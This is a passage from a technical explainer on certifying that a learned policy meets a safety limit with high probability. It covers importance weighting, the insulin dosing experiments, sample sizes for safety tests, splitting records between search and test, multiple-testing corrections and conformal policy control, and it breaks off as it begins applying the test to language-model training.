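where M(a) is the model's predicted harm after the recorded dose and M(new) is its prediction averaged over the doses that the new policy would give. The average of w × M(a) under the old policy equals M(new), so a mistake in the model cancels out and the estimate stays unbiased, provided that the weights are correct and that the model was fitted on other data, such as the candidate set. The name refers to the fact that the estimate is also right on average if the model is correct and the weights are not. Nan Jiang and Lihong Li extended the method to sequences of decisions in 2015.

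With a model that predicts 3% harm after either dose, the variance of the flipped score in the example drops from 6.9 to about 0.24. That is no better than the direct bound, because a model can remove the variation that comes from the weights on harmless days but cannot predict which rare days will be harmful. The scores can also be negative now, ranging from −7.76, on a harmful day with a reduced dose, to 1.24. A guaranteed lower bound requires knowing that minimum, which depends on the largest weight, so the estimator brings back the range problem that flipping the scores had solved.

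### When nobody recorded the old probabilities

All of these weights depend on b(a), which many data sets don't include. A doctor who adjusts a dose by judgement doesn't record how likely each dose was. The analyst can estimate the probabilities from the records, but any error in the estimates carries over to the weights. If the reduced dose had a true probability of 0.1 and the analyst estimates 0.2, its weight falls from 9 to 4.5. A policy that causes episodes on 2.7% of days, all after reduced doses, then appears to cause them on 1.35%.

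More records can fix a poor estimate of this kind, but not a missing variable. Suppose the doctor tends to reduce the dose when the patient plans to exercise, and the records don't mention exercise. Days with reduced doses are then riskier for a reason the weights can't account for, however accurately the analyst estimates how often the doctor reduces the dose. A certificate based on such data has to state that it assumes the estimated probabilities are correct and the doctor had no unrecorded reasons for choosing the doses. The simplest protection is to log the probability of each decision when the old policy makes it.

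Logging does not help if the old policy is deterministic. Such a policy gives the recorded dose with probability 1 and every other dose with probability 0, so a new policy that would usually give other doses has almost no support in the data. The bound on performance remains valid but is too low to be useful. An ordinary insulin calculator is deterministic, so someone has to add randomness before the data can support a test of any other policy.

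### The insulin experiment

The 2019 experiment by Thomas and colleagues added the randomness in the calculator's settings. The standard formula for a dose before a meal is

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers blood sugar. Doctors set both by educated guess. They adjust them at visits every three to six months, according to the 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues. If CR is too small, every dose is too large.

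For each simulated day, the old policy drew a new pair of settings, with CR between 8.5 and 11, CF between 10 and 15, and all values equally likely. The experimenters assumed a doctor had supplied these ranges. They deliberately included both good and dangerous settings for their simulated patient, whose best CR was about 10 and who often had low blood sugar at a CR of 8.5. Each new policy was a different distribution over the settings, and the algorithm chose among 27 of them.

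This design chooses settings at random once a day, so a day with three meals has one weight instead of a product of three ratios. If a candidate draws evenly from a quarter of the old range, days with settings inside that quarter get a weight of 4 and the others get 0. The mean squared weight is then 4, so the effective sample size for 75 days is about 19. Keeping the new distributions inside the old range also satisfies the support condition.

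The algorithm in the 2017 preprint tests every candidate on all the records, without splitting the data, using Student's t bound. It uses the union bound to divide δ among these tests and one more bound on the old policy. With 27 candidates and δ = 5%, each bound would get about 0.18%. This works for a short list of candidates fixed in advance. The score was a penalty for low blood sugar, and the 2019 version also used an approximate model of the patient as a control variate, a prediction subtracted to reduce noise, as in the doubly robust estimator. Thomas and colleagues found that the model reduced noise effectively but wasn't good enough to choose the settings by itself.

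With about 180 days of data, the constrained algorithm always returned a new policy. The comparison algorithm, which used the same estimates but had no safety constraint, needed roughly 75 days of data before its choices were safe 95% of the time. At about that point, the constrained algorithm began to return policies often, so the guarantee required little extra data in this problem.

The new policies also increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. The constraint didn't cover high blood sugar, and in this simulated patient any change that reduced episodes of low blood sugar increased episodes of high blood sugar, and vice versa. The experimenters reran the test with a constraint on time with high blood sugar, and again with one on time below 70 mg/dL (the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia). The algorithm enforced both constraints, in 32 trials of each. The constraint on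 time below the threshold needed more data than the original penalty, probably because the penalty also counted days that came close to an episode, while time below the threshold is zero on most days.

No violations occurred in the 200 trials. By the exact binomial bound, this is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.5%, so it supports the 5% claim for this patient. It is a weak test of the t bound, however. The penalties have a long tail on the dangerous side, where the t bound errs, but the clearest candidates were much safer than the old policy, and an algorithm rarely makes a mistake with those. Without the control variate, violations did occur, but at a rate still well below 5%.

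The experiment also covers only one simulated adult, whose metabolism follows fixed equations, and a policy with two settings. If a policy made a separate random choice at every meal for a week, each weight would be a product of 21 ratios. Even if each ratio had a mean square of only 1.5, a week of records would count for about as much as 1/5,000 of a week collected under the new policy.

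## How much safety data a test needs, and how a candidate is chosen to pass it

A safety test can pass a policy that breaks the constraint or reject one that meets it. If the bound is guaranteed, the probability of the first mistake is at most δ at any sample size, but the probability of the second has no such limit. The chance that a good policy passes, called the test's power, depends on how good the policy is and how many records the safety set holds.

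Suppose the limit is harm on 4% of days and the manufacturer uses the exact binomial bound at δ = 5%. Even with no harm recorded, the bound doesn't drop below 4% until the records cover 74 days, so the manufacturer can't release any rule, good or bad, on ten days of records.

With an approximate bound, a small sample can also cause more bad policies to pass, as the t bound did with rare harms. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) found high error rates with bounds that treat the estimates as normally distributed. They used records from a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company to look for a policy that would keep more users without raising messaging costs by more than 50%, and they allowed an error rate of 10%. When they split samples of more than 500 records, the error rate stayed below 10%. With 500 or fewer, it reached 44% when they kept only a quarter of the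 records for the test. The same splits with guaranteed bounds produced no errors.

The 44% is a share of the returned policies, not of all runs, so the algorithm broke the 10% limit only if it returned a policy in more than about 23% of runs.

### How often a good policy passes

Take a dosing rule that causes harm on 3% of days, with a limit of 4% and δ = 5%. The rule is good, but the manufacturer doesn't know that. In a large sample the t bound's margin is about 1.645 standard errors, so the rule passes only if the sample mean lands at least that far below the limit. The chance of this is approximately

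Pr(pass) ≈ Φ(Δ√m / σ − z),

where Δ is the gap between the limit and the true rate, m is the number of records in the safety set, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, z is 1.645 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here Δ is 0.01 and σ is 0.171. With 500 days, the gap is 1.31 standard errors, and the rule passes about 37% of the time. With 1,000 days it passes 58% of the time, and with 2,500 days 90%.

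Solving for m gives the number of records needed for a chosen pass rate:

m ≈ [(z + z′) σ / Δ]²,

where z′ is 1.28 for a pass rate of 90% and 0.84 for 80%.

The formula is slightly optimistic, because harmful days come in whole numbers. Counting the samples that pass gives these rates for the 3% rule:

| Days in the safety set | Formula | t bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37% | 36% | 26% |
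| 1,000 | 58% | 55% | 47% |
| 2,500 | 90% | 89% | 84% |

The t bound's advantage comes partly from a higher error rate. At these sample sizes, a rule just over the 4% limit passes the t test in 6% to 7% of samples, compared with about 4% for the exact test.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the 3% rule would almost never pass on 2,500 days of data. The margin shrinks to one percentage point only at about 15,000 days, and the rule then passes half the time, because the sample mean is as likely to fall above 3% as below it. Passing 90% of the time takes about 20,800 days, more than eight times as many as with the t bound.

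The amount of data a test needs depends far more on the gap Δ than on δ. A rule with a true rate of 3.5% has half the gap of the 3% rule and needs about 11,600 days, rather than 2,500, for a 90% pass rate under the t bound. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% for the 3% rule raises the requirement only to about 5,600 days. A manufacturer can therefore get stronger evidence with fairly little extra data, provided the rule is comfortably inside the limit. Records from an older policy count for less, in line with their effective sample size. With the two-dose policies described earlier, 8.11 weighted days are worth about one ordinary day, so the 2,500-day requirement rises to roughly 20,000 weighted days.

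The gap between a candidate policy and its limit can be tiny. In the text-message data, which had about 13,000 records for choosing and testing policies, the smallest gap was about 0.008 standard errors. By the formula, certifying that policy 90% of the time would take more than a billion records. An algorithm would do better to test a different policy, but it is hard to tell from the data which one. Cho and colleagues found that, with 12,000 records and guaranteed bounds, neither splitting the data nor testing every policy with a correction for multiple tests returned a new policy in more than 34% of runs.

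When the standard algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), it doesn't estimate how many more records the user needs to collect, and UMass lists this among its open problems. The user can get a rough estimate by putting the candidate policy's harm rate on the candidate set into the formula, but that rate is usually too low because the search favoured policies that looked safe on that set. The experiments library that Hoag and colleagues built is more direct. It runs the whole algorithm many times on data sets of different sizes and plots how often it returns a solution. In their example, where the goal was to predict house prices equally well for two zip codes, the algorithm returned no solution until it had about 1,000 data points.

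### Rare harms

For rare harms, the minimum sample size is the number of records needed when none of them contains a failure. Certifying a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at δ = 5% takes at least 2,995 records, the smallest number m for which 0.999^m is at most 0.05. If each record is one day from the same patient, that is more than eight years of data, and it is enough only if the days are independent. The minimum is about 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million records.

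The choice of bound matters even more here. If the data contain no failures, the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 8,600 records to bound the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, while Hoeffding's needs about 1.5 million.

A manufacturer who collects exactly 2,995 records is betting that none of them contains a failure. The table shows how often two good rules pass the exact test with a limit of 1 in 1,000:

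| Records | Most failures that pass | True rate 1 in 10,000 | True rate 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 92% | 31% |
| 25,500 | 17 | nearly 100% | 90% |

A rule with a tenth of the allowed failure rate passes easily with a few thousand records, but one with half the allowed rate needs about 25,500. A test planned around the number of records needed when no failures occur therefore tends to return "No Solution Found" (NSF).

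### Dividing the records between search and test

The test can't use any record that the search uses. If the candidate set takes a fifth of the records, the test's margin is 12% wider than it would be with all of them. The margin is 29% wider if the candidate set takes two-fifths, and twice as wide if it takes three-quarters. With 2,500 days in total, the 3% rule would pass 84% of the time if the candidate set takes a fifth of the days and 73% of the time if it takes two-fifths.

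That comparison assumes the search finds the same rule either way, but a larger candidate set should lead to a better one. If the extra records led the search to a rule with a true rate of 2.8%, that rule would pass 88% of the time after the two-fifths split. A small improvement in the candidate can raise the chance of passing by more than the loss of 500 test records lowers it.

The 2015 algorithm puts one-fifth of the records in the candidate set. Researchers often keep this set small to avoid losing power in the test, as Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) explain in *CSPI-MT*. The UMass tutorial calls its own 40% share arbitrary and says that the best division remains an open question.

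In 2025 experiments on simulated data, Cho and colleagues gave the search 25%, 50% or 75% of 1,000 records to choose among 2,500 possible policies. The algorithm returned a new policy in 51%, 40% and 21% of 300 runs, respectively, and the average improvement fell in the same order. None of the returned policies broke the constraint. This is some evidence for a small candidate set, but they didn't try a share below 25%, and the search had little to learn because each policy applied a cutoff to one of five fixed scores. A search over the weights of a neural network would probably need a larger share.

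Work on other statistical tests also suggests that no single splitting ratio is best. *On the choice of the splitting ratio* (2022) studies a test that estimates a model on one part of the data and compares likelihoods on the other. The best ratio depends on the number of free parameters in the model and in the hypothesis under test, and can be found with a short calculation. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) generates many artificial data sets, tries each split from 1% to 99% on all of them, and applies the split with the highest power to the real data. A manufacturer could do the same for a safety test, as long as the simulations don't use records that later go into the safety set.

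UMass suggests treating the split as an optimal stopping problem, in which the search keeps taking records from the safety set until taking more would hurt. The proof of the guarantee would still hold if each decision to continue depended only on records already taken, because the remaining records would have played no part in choosing the policy.

### Predicting the test during the search

The guarantee holds however the search picks its candidate, so a careless search only lowers the chance of passing the test, though it can lower it a lot. UMass notes that if the search simply maximises performance, the result will often be unsafe and the algorithm will return NSF ("No Solution Found"). To avoid this, the search usually predicts whether each policy would pass the test and prefers those it expects to pass.

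Thomas and colleagues built this into the 2015 algorithm, which had to keep performance above a baseline. During the search, each policy gets a score:

- its predicted performance, if its predicted lower bound is at or above the baseline
- the predicted lower bound itself, if that bound is below the baseline.

The second rule helps when no policy found so far looks likely to pass. If all failing policies had the same score, the scores wouldn't show which changes brought a policy closer to passing.

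The predicted bound uses the candidate data but the safety set's size. For the t version it is

X̄ − t(1−δ, m−1) · σ̂ / √m,

where X̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation on the candidate set and m is the number of records in the safety set. Suppose there are 100 candidate records and 400 safety records. If the search used 100 in the formula, the predicted margin would be about twice as wide as the real one, and the search would discard policies that the test would have passed. The bootstrap version makes the same adjustment by drawing m records in each resample, however many the candidate set holds.

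The search predicts each policy's performance with weighted importance sampling, the biased but lower-variance estimate described earlier. The bias can lead the search to a worse policy, but it can't weaken the guarantee, because the safety test doesn't use that estimate.

UMass' *Candidate Selection* applies the same idea to an upper bound on harm. A policy whose predicted bounds are all at most zero gets its ordinary performance score. Any other policy gets −100,000 minus the amounts by which its predicted bounds exceed zero. The large penalty keeps every policy that looks unsafe below every policy that looks safe, and the subtracted amounts steer the search towards safety. The tutorial starts from the ordinary least-squares line and adjusts it with a general-purpose optimiser.

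### Why the prediction is too optimistic

When the objective and the constraint conflict, the best-scoring policy is usually one that only just passes the predicted test. In the hiring problem, for example, improving accuracy moves the slope of the line away from the values that satisfy the constraint, so the search stops where the predicted bound reaches zero. Even if the candidate set gave exactly the right mean and spread, that policy would fail the safety test about half the time, because the mean of the safety set is as likely to be worse than expected as better.

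The search also overfits. In Cho and colleagues' run with 500 text-message records, the chosen policy looked safe on the half of the data used to select it but failed on the other half.

To address this, UMass doubles the margin in the prediction but keeps the ordinary margin in the test. A candidate then has to look safe by two margins, so its expected bound in the real test is one margin below zero. If the candidate set gave the right mean, that policy would pass about 95% of the time. UMass calls the doubling "a hack" and lists a more principled replacement as an open problem. Chittepu and colleagues likewise train language models against a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint.

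Doubling the margin is a crude correction because the margin depends on the size of the safety set, while the search's errors come from the candidate set. Suppose a manufacturer compares 100 dosing rules that all cause harm on 5% of days, when the limit is 4%. Each rule has its own 200 candidate days, and the safety set will hold 800 days. The luckiest rule will typically show about three harmful days, or 1.5%. Its predicted bound is 2.2%, or 2.9% with the margin doubled, so it passes the search either way. On the safety set it will cause harm on about 40 days, which puts the t bound near 6.3%, and the algorithm returns NSF. A wide enough margin would have made the search reject this rule, but the right width depends on how many rules the search compares and how similar they are.

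### Staying close to the old policy

Thomas and colleagues instead limited how far the search could move from the initial policy. They replaced each policy π that the search considered with a mixture,

α × π + (1 − α) × (initial policy),

where α is between 0 and 1. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. At α = 0 the search can't change anything, and at α = 1 it can go anywhere.

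A small α prevents overfitting but may exclude the best policies, so the algorithm chooses α by k-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the candidate set into k parts, with k at most 20.
2. For a given α, search for the best mixture on all but one part, then compute its score on the part left out.
3. Repeat until each part has been the one left out, and average the scores.
4. Keep the α with the highest average, and run the search once more on the whole candidate set.

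The score in step 2 comes from records that the search didn't use, so a policy can't raise it by fitting noise in the search data. With 20 parts, each value of α takes 20 searches. No step uses the safety set.

Staying close to the old policy also makes the old records more useful. In the two-dose example, moving only halfway to the new policy cuts the mean squared weight from 8.11 to 2.78, which nearly triples the effective sample size. This halfway policy would give the reduced dose 50% of the time instead of 90%, and would get only half of any benefit.

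*Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies systems that make a prediction only when they are confident enough, instead divides the planning data a second time. One part produces eight candidate designs, another part is used to pick the best, and the system then refits that design on all the planning data. The second split helps only if the reduction in bias outweighs the loss from smaller samples, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

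*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) limits the change case by case. Its algorithm finds a set of policies that all look nearly optimal on half the data. Where another policy in the set disagrees with the best-looking one, the algorithm can abstain and leave the decision to a default, such as the existing policy or a human expert. If the data were clear only about large meals, the algorithm could adopt a new dose for those meals and keep the old one for exercise days, whereas a mixture would move part of the way towards the new policy in both situations.

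### Results on Mountain Car

Thomas and colleagues tested the single-batch algorithm on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. They set the baseline to an estimate of the initial policy's performance and δ to 5%, and ran 100 trials for each dataset size (50, 200, 900 and 5,000 recorded trajectories).

With the simple search and no cross-validation, the concentration bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It produced improvements with 900, of which 720 were used for the test. The next smaller batch was 200, so the requirement could be well below 900. As in the experiments described earlier, Student's t and the BCa bootstrap needed less data. With 200 trajectories, both gave policies with an average performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

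Thomas and colleagues report, without showing the data, that cross-validation reduced the concentration bound's requirement to 400 trajectories. Choosing the candidate this way saved more than half the trajectories without changing the bound or the guarantee. Cross-validation helps less as data accumulate, because a large candidate set leaves less noise to fit. When Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm repeatedly on growing data, they used cross-validation only until the first new policy passed, because continuing it took much longer and improved the results little.

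## Testing several candidates or reusing the safety data

Suppose a manufacturer tests a dosing rule on 2,500 days of safety data and the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF). The easiest way to try again is to adjust the rule and rerun the test on the same days, but then the safety data has influenced the new candidate, which violates the first premise of the proof given earlier.

### Retrying after a failed test

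Using new safety data for each run restores the guarantee for that run. The candidate was chosen without the new data, so the run releases a bad rule with probability at most δ. But over k runs, the chance of at least one bad release can reach 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is at most kδ and close to kδ when kδ is small. A manufacturer who runs the algorithm every month at δ = 5%, each time on new data, could have a 46% chance of releasing at least one bad rule within a year.

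To keep the total error rate within δ however many runs there are, the manufacturer can give run k an error rate of δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the intermediate terms cancel, and the error rates of the first k runs add up to δ × k/(k+1). The table applies this to δ = 5% and the rule from the previous section, which causes harm on 3% of days (the limit is 4%). The last two columns use the same approximate formula as before.

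| Run | Error rate for this run | Total used so far | Safety days for a 90% pass rate | Pass rate with 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3,060 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 3,930 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | 4,470 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 6,150 | 35% |

A single test at the full 5% level would need about 2,500 days. Any other schedule whose levels add up to at most δ also works, so a manufacturer who plans exactly four runs could run each one at the 1.25% level.

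Whether a retry needs fresh data depends on how much the failed test revealed. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measure this in bits. If everything an analyst has learned from a data set fits into b bits, the analyst could have learned at most 2^b different things. A test that errs with probability β on any fixed hypothesis therefore errs with probability at most 2^b × β on a hypothesis the analyst chose after seeing those bits.

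A manufacturer who sees only "NSF" after a failure and stops at the first success learns even less. If a third run happens, the first two must have failed, so the safety set can't influence the choice of the third candidate. The union bound then applies, and the schedule in the table keeps the total error within δ even if every run uses the same 2,500 days. UMass' rule that a run after an NSF must use entirely new data is stricter, but it also protects against anything else the manufacturer might have seen.

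Reporting more than the test result makes the safety data harder to reuse. If the program also prints the upper bound to three digits, the manufacturer could receive about 1,000 different messages, and the next test on the same data would need an error rate about 1,000 times smaller. UMass lists giving a reason with a "No Solution Found" (NSF) result as an open problem. A reason computed from the candidate set uses none of the safety data, but one computed from the safety set makes those records less useful for the next test. Also, if the first rule failed because the sample contained unusually many bad days, a similar rule will probably fail on it too.

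### Daedalus and Daedalus2

Thomas and colleagues built repeated testing into an incremental algorithm, Daedalus, in 2015. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the test, which at first contains only the initial policy, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the best predicted performance and collect a batch of new trajectories. Put a fifth of them in the candidate set and the rest in the safety set.
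2. Run the single-batch algorithm on all the data in the two sets.
3. If a new policy passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the safety set.

After an NSF, Daedalus keeps the safety data and adds the next batch to them. This is valid because the search uses only the candidate set and doesn't depend on the failure. Each test has an error rate of at most δ, but the total can still grow with the number of rounds. Thomas and colleagues give the bound over k rounds as min{1, 2δ}. That is correct for two rounds, but three fresh tests at δ = 5% can produce an error 14% of the time, which exceeds the 10% bound, so the formula should almost certainly be min{1, kδ}.

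If the safety set is emptied after each success, the next test starts again from a single batch. Daedalus2 never empties it, so old safety records help test candidates that they influenced, which is the indirect dependence described earlier. Thomas and colleagues accept this because they expect the bias to be small and the benefit of a growing safety set to be large. They add that their concentration bound is so cautious that its safety margin should far exceed the error from reusing the data. This argument is weaker for the bootstrap, whose error rate in their gamma experiment was already near 5%.

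The experiments tested Daedalus2, not Daedalus, on the grid-navigation, Mountain Car and advertising problems described earlier. On Mountain Car with 200 trajectories, Daedalus2 reached an average performance between 0.7 and 0.86 using the t and bootstrap bounds, compared with about 0.6 for the single-batch algorithm. Daedalus2 did better because it collected data with each improved policy, which was closer to the next one, so the importance weights varied less.

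The low error rates reported earlier, below 0.6% in every problem, come from these runs. The guarantee explains little of this, because the Mountain Car runs lasted up to about 18 rounds, for which the union bound would allow an error in 90% of runs. The fixed baseline, an estimate of the initial policy's performance, probably explains more. Once the algorithm has found a much better policy, later candidates tend to be far above that baseline, so the tests are very unlikely to make an error. Later tests would be harder if the user raised the baseline after each success, which Thomas and colleagues mention as an option. The advertising curves also average only ten trials, and seeing no errors in ten trials is consistent with an error rate as high as 26%.

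### Testing a list of candidates

A manufacturer with several candidates can test them all on one safety set if the list was complete before anyone looked at that set. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for a finished model with an adjustable setting, such as the confidence threshold above which it reports a diagnosis. The method tests each setting against the hypothesis that it breaks the limit, and keeps the probability of even one wrong pass at or below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes is then acceptable, so the user can pick the best performer among them using the same data.

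The simplest such procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of N candidates at δ/N. The margin of a t bound then grows slowly with N. At δ = 5% in large samples, correcting for five candidates widens the margin by 41%, as much as setting aside half the records for a search would, and correcting for 100 candidates doubles it. The correction is stricter than necessary when candidates resemble each other, because their errors then tend to coincide.

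Fixed-order testing avoids the correction. The user orders the candidates before seeing the safety data, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The probability of passing any bad candidate is at most δ, because the procedure would have to pass the earliest bad candidate in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

For example, suppose a simulator can run five dosing rules on the same 2,500 days. From the lowest dose to the highest, they cause harm on 1%, 2%, 3%, 4.5% and 6% of days, and the limit is 4%. The manufacturer doesn't know these rates but expects harm to rise with the dose. By the same formula, the 3% rule passes about 73% of the time with the Bonferroni correction and 90% of the time with fixed-order testing, because the two safer rules almost always pass.

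In this scheme, a pass allows the next rule to be tested on the same data at the same error level, and a failure ends the procedure. A manufacturer can start with the lowest dose and move up one rule at a time, but one who starts with the highest and works down after each failure has no guarantee. If the order is poor, a rule that would have passed may never be tested because an earlier one failed.

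Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a compromise that gives each candidate a share of δ and, when a candidate passes, transfers its share to chosen neighbours. In one experiment, an image classifier had to recognise unfamiliar images and give reliable answers on the rest. It had two thresholds with about a million possible combinations, and the test used 8,000 images. At δ = 10%, the procedure broke a limit about 10% of the time, so it used the whole error allowance despite the number of combinations.

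All of these procedures still need a data split, because the model and the list of candidates must come from data not used in the tests. When the candidates have no natural order, Angelopoulos and colleagues split the data again to learn one.

### The reusable holdout

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know the later candidates in advance, because each one depends on how the previous ones did. Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for this case. A program called Thresholdout guards the safety set, while the analyst has full access to the candidate set. For each question, such as how often a dosing rule causes harm, it does the following:

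1. Compute the rate on both sets.
2. If the rates differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, report the rate on the candidate set.
3. Otherwise, report the safety-set rate with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget of allowed discrepancies.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst who hasn't overfitted learns only that the two rates agree. Otherwise, noise in the answer hides the effect of any single record. This is the idea behind differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. Dwork and colleagues show that it also prevents overfitting to the safety set, however the analyst chooses the questions.

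With *n* records, the number of questions an analyst can ask may grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than *n*². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitting as a weakness and proposes a method to address it that also covers a much wider class of hypotheses.

The practical obstacle is the amount of data. Suppose the manufacturer wants answers to 100 questions, all within one percentage point of the truth with 95% probability, and allows a single discrepancy. The theorem by Dwork and colleagues requires about 138 million records. If the manufacturer fixed the 100 questions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction would require about 41,500. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible, and the method may work with far less data than the theorem requires, but a certificate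 can rely only on proven bounds. An error of one percentage point is also too large for checking a 1% limit on bad days.

### Testing one policy as records arrive

A failed test may only mean that the sample was too small, so the manufacturer might keep the same rule, collect more days of data and test again on the full sample. This isn't safe with the ordinary bounds, which hold only at one sample size chosen in advance. If a rule is just over the limit and the manufacturer tests it at 5% after 1,000 days and again after 2,000, it passes at least once about 8% of the time. If the manufacturer tested after every new day, such a rule would almost certainly pass eventually.

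A confidence sequence is a bound that the user can recompute after every record, and the probability that it ever falls below the true mean is at most δ. The manufacturer can then stop whenever the result is good enough, or continue after a disappointing one, without adjusting δ.

The betting method described earlier produces such a sequence. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the rule is bad, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $1/δ is at most δ. If the 30 harmful days in the earlier example were evenly spread, the gambler would have passed the required $20 around day 600, and the manufacturer could have stopped testing then. If she had only $10 after 1,000 days, she could keep betting with it.

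A confidence sequence gives a looser bound at any one sample size. In the earlier example, even the best fixed bet gave a looser bound than the exact binomial method. A confidence sequence also covers only one policy, so if the manufacturer changes the rule after a failure, the new rule needs its own sequence and its own share of δ. UMass lists confidence sequences and the reusable holdout as possible ways to reuse safety data after an NSF, but treats how to do so as an open question.

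### Choosing and testing on the same records

*SNPL* (short for "safe noisy policy learning"), from 2025, applies the idea behind the reusable holdout to a fixed list of policies. Cho and colleagues use all the available records both to choose a policy and to test it, and they limit how much the choice can depend on any one record. A selection method is stable in their sense if replacing one record changes the probability of any selection by at most a small factor. The algorithm has four steps:

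1. For each policy on the list, compute how comfortably it meets each constraint, allowing for uncertainty, and take the worst result.
2. Add random noise to this number and to the pass mark. Keep the policy if it clears the noisy mark, and stop after a set number of policies.
3. Compute new bounds for the policies kept, with a slightly smaller error allowance to pay for the selection.
4. Among those whose bounds meet every constraint, return the one with the best estimated goal outcome. If there is none, return the existing policy.

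In the text-message study, the algorithm cut the list from 2,949 policies to at most ten. This selection reduced the error allowance from 10% to about 8%, but the correction for multiple tests then had to cover only ten policies. Overall, the main term of the margin was about 28% narrower.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on samples drawn from the study's records. With 12,000 records and guaranteed bounds, SNPL returned a new policy in 99% of 300 runs, against 34% for the best other method. Its average gain in user retention was 2.5 times that of the best alternative. With bounds based on the normal approximation, SNPL led by about 30 percentage points at 1,000 records, but at 4,000 the Bonferroni correction produced the larger average gain. SNPL never returned a policy that broke a constraint, judged by true effects that Cho and colleagues had to estimate from the data.

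SNPL did well here because the effects were tiny compared with the noise. In their simulated data, with clearer effects and 1,000 records, it did much worse:

| Method | New policy returned, 2,500 policies | New policy returned, 500 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, all records | 54% | 63% |
| Splitting, a quarter for the search | 51% | 47% |
| SNPL | 20% | 19% |

With 2,500 policies, splitting also gave a larger average improvement than the Bonferroni correction (0.051 against 0.036), because it picked better policies when it found any.

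SNPL also needs a finite list of policies that doesn't come from the records under test. Cho and colleagues built theirs from most of the study's 1.2 million records and left about 13,000 for SNPL, so the benefit of not splitting the data applied to only about 1% of it. Because SNPL adds noise, two runs on the same records can return different policies.

### Regulating a policy instead of certifying it

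*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how to adjust an unsafe policy until it meets the limit, which a safety test can't do. The method starts with a policy already known to be safe and an optimised policy from any source. It caps the optimised policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

In the two-dose example, the safe policy gives the reduced dose 10% of the time and the optimised one gives it 90% of the time. With β = 3, the probability of the reduced dose is capped at 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the standard dose keeps its probability of 0.1. After rescaling, the policy gives the reduced dose 75% of the time. The policy is the same as the safe one at β = 1/9, gives each dose half the time at β = 1, and is the same as the optimised one at β = 9.

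The algorithm raises β from its lowest value and, at each step, estimates the harm by applying importance weights to the safe policy's records. It adds one imaginary record with the worst possible harm, much as Gaffke's bound does, and picks the last β before the estimate exceeds the limit. To run the resulting policy, a program can draw actions from the safe or the optimised policy and reject some at random, so no model needs retraining.

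With this flexibility, the guarantee is instead that expected harm, averaged over the data sets the user might have collected, stays within the limit plus a term that depends on how much β changes when one record changes. This doesn't imply the high-probability guarantee, because harmless runs can offset harmful ones in the average. The high-probability guarantee doesn't imply the average one either. If the limit is harm on 5% of days, a safety test at δ = 5% could let one manufacturer in 20 release a rule that caused harm every day while the rest released rules that caused harm on exactly 5% of days, for an average of 9.75%.

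Markov's inequality can turn a bound on the average rate into a high-probability claim, but the average must be much lower than the rate claimed. A manufacturer who wanted 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% would have to keep the average at or below 0.25%.

Regulation can also give a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than on average. The manufacturer could list the values of β in rising order, test each policy at the full δ on safety data, and release the last one before the first failure. This fixed-order testing requires wider margins. *Conformal Policy Control* gives some evidence of the difference in an experiment with a related method, which removes doubtful claims from answers to medical questions. Both that method and Learn then Test kept the share of false claims within the limit, but the one with the average guarantee kept at least as many true claims, and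 often many more.

In the method's main experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols as a stand-in for designing proteins. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually violated the design rules. With the method, the violation rate followed the chosen limit. Limits above 60%, which are far looser than any a doctor would accept, slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

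Some of the assumptions are also stronger than those of a safety test. The initial policy's true harm has to be within the limit, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can fall back on a policy of unknown safety because its guarantee doesn't cover that policy. The proof also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation when the data come from several rounds of policies. The experiments used approximations, treating all the past policies as a single mixture and estimating the largest weight from a sample.

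## Applying the test to language models

In June 2025, Chittepu and colleagues applied the safety test to language models in a method called high-confidence reinforcement learning from human feedback (HC-RLHF). The policy is a model that writes answers to prompts, and each record is a prompt. The constraint caps the average harmfulness of the answers, as scored by a second model trained on human judgements.

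### A reward model and a cost model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to fit a language model to people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a number, to agree with those choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

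1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

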